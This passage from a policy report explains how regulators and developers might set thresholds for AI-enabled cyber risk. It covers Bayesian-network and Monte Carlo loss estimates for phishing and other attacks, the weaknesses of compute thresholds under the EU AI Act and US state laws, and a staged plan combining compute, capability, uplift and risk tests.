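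The success rate in this formula depends on both attackers and defenders. Jackson and colleagues propose estimating such quantities with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables, or nodes, connected by arrows. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its possible states, depending on the states of the nodes that point to it.

Their example network for phishing links variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to whether an employee opens a malicious email. It shows how to organize the evidence but does not estimate the risk.

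A smaller network with partly invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which an automated AI system got 54% of people to click, about the same as human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Suppose these rates apply to skillful and ordinary emails that reach an inbox. Filters miss 30% of the skillful emails and 10% of the ordinary ones, and attackers without AI write skillful emails 20% of the time. The chance that any one email gets a click is then

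(0.2 × 0.3 × 0.54) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.12) = 0.042, or 4.2%

If AI raises the share of skillful emails to 80%, the chance becomes

(0.8 × 0.3 × 0.54) + (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.12) = 0.132, or 13.2%

The estimate changes again when defenses are included. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If companies' filters did as well against both kinds of email, the chance of a click would fall to about 1.3%, which is lower than before attackers had AI. This is probably too optimistic, because real attackers would adapt to the filters. Even so, a planner who measures only how persuasive a model's emails are could be wrong about whether the risk has risen or fallen.

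Planners can also use the network to infer the likely causes of an outcome. With AI and the original filters, an email that got a click has a 98% chance of being skillful. They can also vary one input at a time to see which defense would reduce the risk most.

### Estimates for nine kinds of attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) went further in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculating losses for nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. The research organization SaferAI led the work, which follows the steps in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

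For each scenario, they first used past incidents and expert advice to estimate the risk without AI. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks on two hacking benchmarks. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly drew a value for each factor from its plausible range and multiplied the values together to give a range of possible losses.

By these estimates, the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. In some scenarios it mainly increased the number of attackers, while in others it mainly raised their success rate or the damage from each attack.

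The estimates are fragile. Nine human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, the estimates came from language models playing five invented experts. The models also assessed the ransomware scenario, where they agreed closely with the human experts on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the models'.

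The method may also have produced some of the apparent reductions in risk. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues calculated the average as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the most likely number of attackers without AI is estimated at 20, with a range of 10 to 100, which gives an average of about 32. If a language model's estimate with AI is also 20, but with a narrower range of 15 to 30, the average falls to about 21. The calculated risk drops by a third although the most likely number has not changed. Murray and colleagues think this effect partly explains why AI seemed to reduce risk in two of the scenarios.

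They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their calculations also assume that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous abilities, so they cannot show how much a developer's safeguards would reduce the risk.

### Weak data and false precision

Critics of risk thresholds can point out that much of the necessary data does not exist, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often keep successful attacks secret. Official totals are also hard to interpret. The FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint. The reported losses probably exclude some of the damage from larger crimes that began with a phishing email.

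Small errors also multiply. If each of the four inputs to the formula is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the total will typically be wrong by a factor of four. If all four are double their true values, the total will be 16 times too high. In the example with the $500 million limit, the model crosses the limit when the success rate reaches 4.5%, compared with 3% under fast repair. Experts who disagree by a factor of ten about the total cannot reliably tell those two cases apart.

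Murray and colleagues reply that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. A vague label such as "significant risk" involves the same guesses but leaves them unstated. Analysts can also avoid some false precision by reporting the chance of exceeding the limit. For example, a government might act if there were at least a 10% chance of added losses above $500 million.

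Risk estimates are more reliable for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether a model is just above or just below a limit. If analysts overestimate the loss per attack by a factor of two, a safeguard that halves the success rate still halves the expected loss, because the error inflates the estimates with and without the safeguard by the same factor.

Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks partly because they think Monte Carlo simulation usually needs a lot of historical data. The two methods can be used together, as Murray and colleagues did, relying on expert judgment where data was missing. Either method needs to be checked against real events. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving a network only the information available before a known attack and seeing whether it predicts the attack. One of their test cases is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025,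 in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

Even with perfect data, someone would still have to decide how much loss is too much. Jackson and colleagues call this a question for society, since most of the people who suffer from cyberattacks do not decide whether to release a model. A company that chose both the limit and the assumptions could make almost any model pass, for example by assuming that repairs will be fast.

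### Counting computing power

Training a model involves an enormous number of additions and multiplications, known as floating-point operations. For a standard language model, engineers commonly estimate the total as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

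Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (ai-act-law.eu). The model in this example would fall just below that threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would put it just above, although its abilities would hardly differ.

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Illinois has also passed a law on the most powerful models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three state laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

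A fixed numerical threshold soon becomes outdated. The EU's threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The European Commission can change the number but had not committed to doing so.

The argument has since reached the United States, where David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said it was about 100 times below the computing power of leading models and could burden smaller developers, to the advantage of richer ones. The burden would depend on what the threshold triggers, since a short test would cost a small company far less than a full safety program.

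Raising the number would not solve the deeper problem that training compute is a poor guide to danger. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names three developments that weaken the connection:

- **More efficient training** lets developers get the same ability from fewer operations. If the amount needed halves every year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations will take less than 10²⁵ in about three years and four months.
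- **Distillation** trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model can gain some of the larger one's skill without repeating most of its training.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewards a model for successful attempts, which can add a lot of skill at tasks such as writing exploits.

Computing power used after training also matters. Lyptus Research more than tripled one model's time horizon on hacking tasks by letting it use more tokens, without changing its training compute. Compute thresholds also do not account for access. OpenAI's specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber completes many advanced security requests that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol does not. A count of training operations would probably not reveal this difference.

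Like Heim and Koessler, the Frontier Model Forum suggests using computing power as a first filter. Evaluators would then compare each selected model with a reference model to see whether the general abilities relevant to a risk have changed materially.

### How the five kinds of threshold compare

The table rates each kind of threshold on the four tests of a good threshold. The ratings are judgments, and a carefully written threshold could do better than the rating for its kind.

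| Threshold | Tracks harm | Measurable before harm | Triggers a definite action | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human level | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Capability | Fair | Good | Good, if its terms are defined | Fair |
| Uplift | Good | Fair, but slow | Good, if the amount is fixed first | Fair |
| Risk | Best in principle | Poor | Good, if there is an agreed limit | Poor |
| Compute | Poor | Best | Good | Good |

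A human-level threshold rates poorly on three tests because definitions differ on which tasks and which people to use, and a company can choose whichever comparison suits it. A risk threshold comes closest to measuring what a government cares about, but it depends on the most assumptions. A compute threshold depends on few assumptions but measures those concerns much less directly.

Because their weaknesses differ, a developer or regulator can use four of them in stages:

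1. **Before training, use compute.** Planned training above a set amount requires the developer to notify the regulator and prepare tests and security. A smaller model enters the process if it matches a reference model already known to be dangerous.
2. **During training and before release, test capabilities.** If the developer cannot rule out a dangerous one, it tightens its controls immediately.
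3. **For models that raise concern, measure uplift.** Trials with the relevant groups of people show who would gain most from the model and which bottleneck it removes, so that the developer can aim its safeguards there.
4. **For decisions about release, estimate risk.** The developer compares expected losses under different safeguards and levels of access, using ranges and publishing its assumptions.

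Protection should begin before the later stages. OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra to the Critical rating, and a trial as large as Amazon's would hardly fit into that time. Trial results and risk estimates can then help decide whether to keep, strengthen or relax existing controls.

Risk estimates also need updating after release, as evidence arrives about real attacks and repairs. In the example with the $500 million limit, if records showed that faster repair had cut the success rate of attacks from 6% to 3%, wider access to the same model could be justified. If the rate later rose above 4.5%, the government would have to restrict access again.
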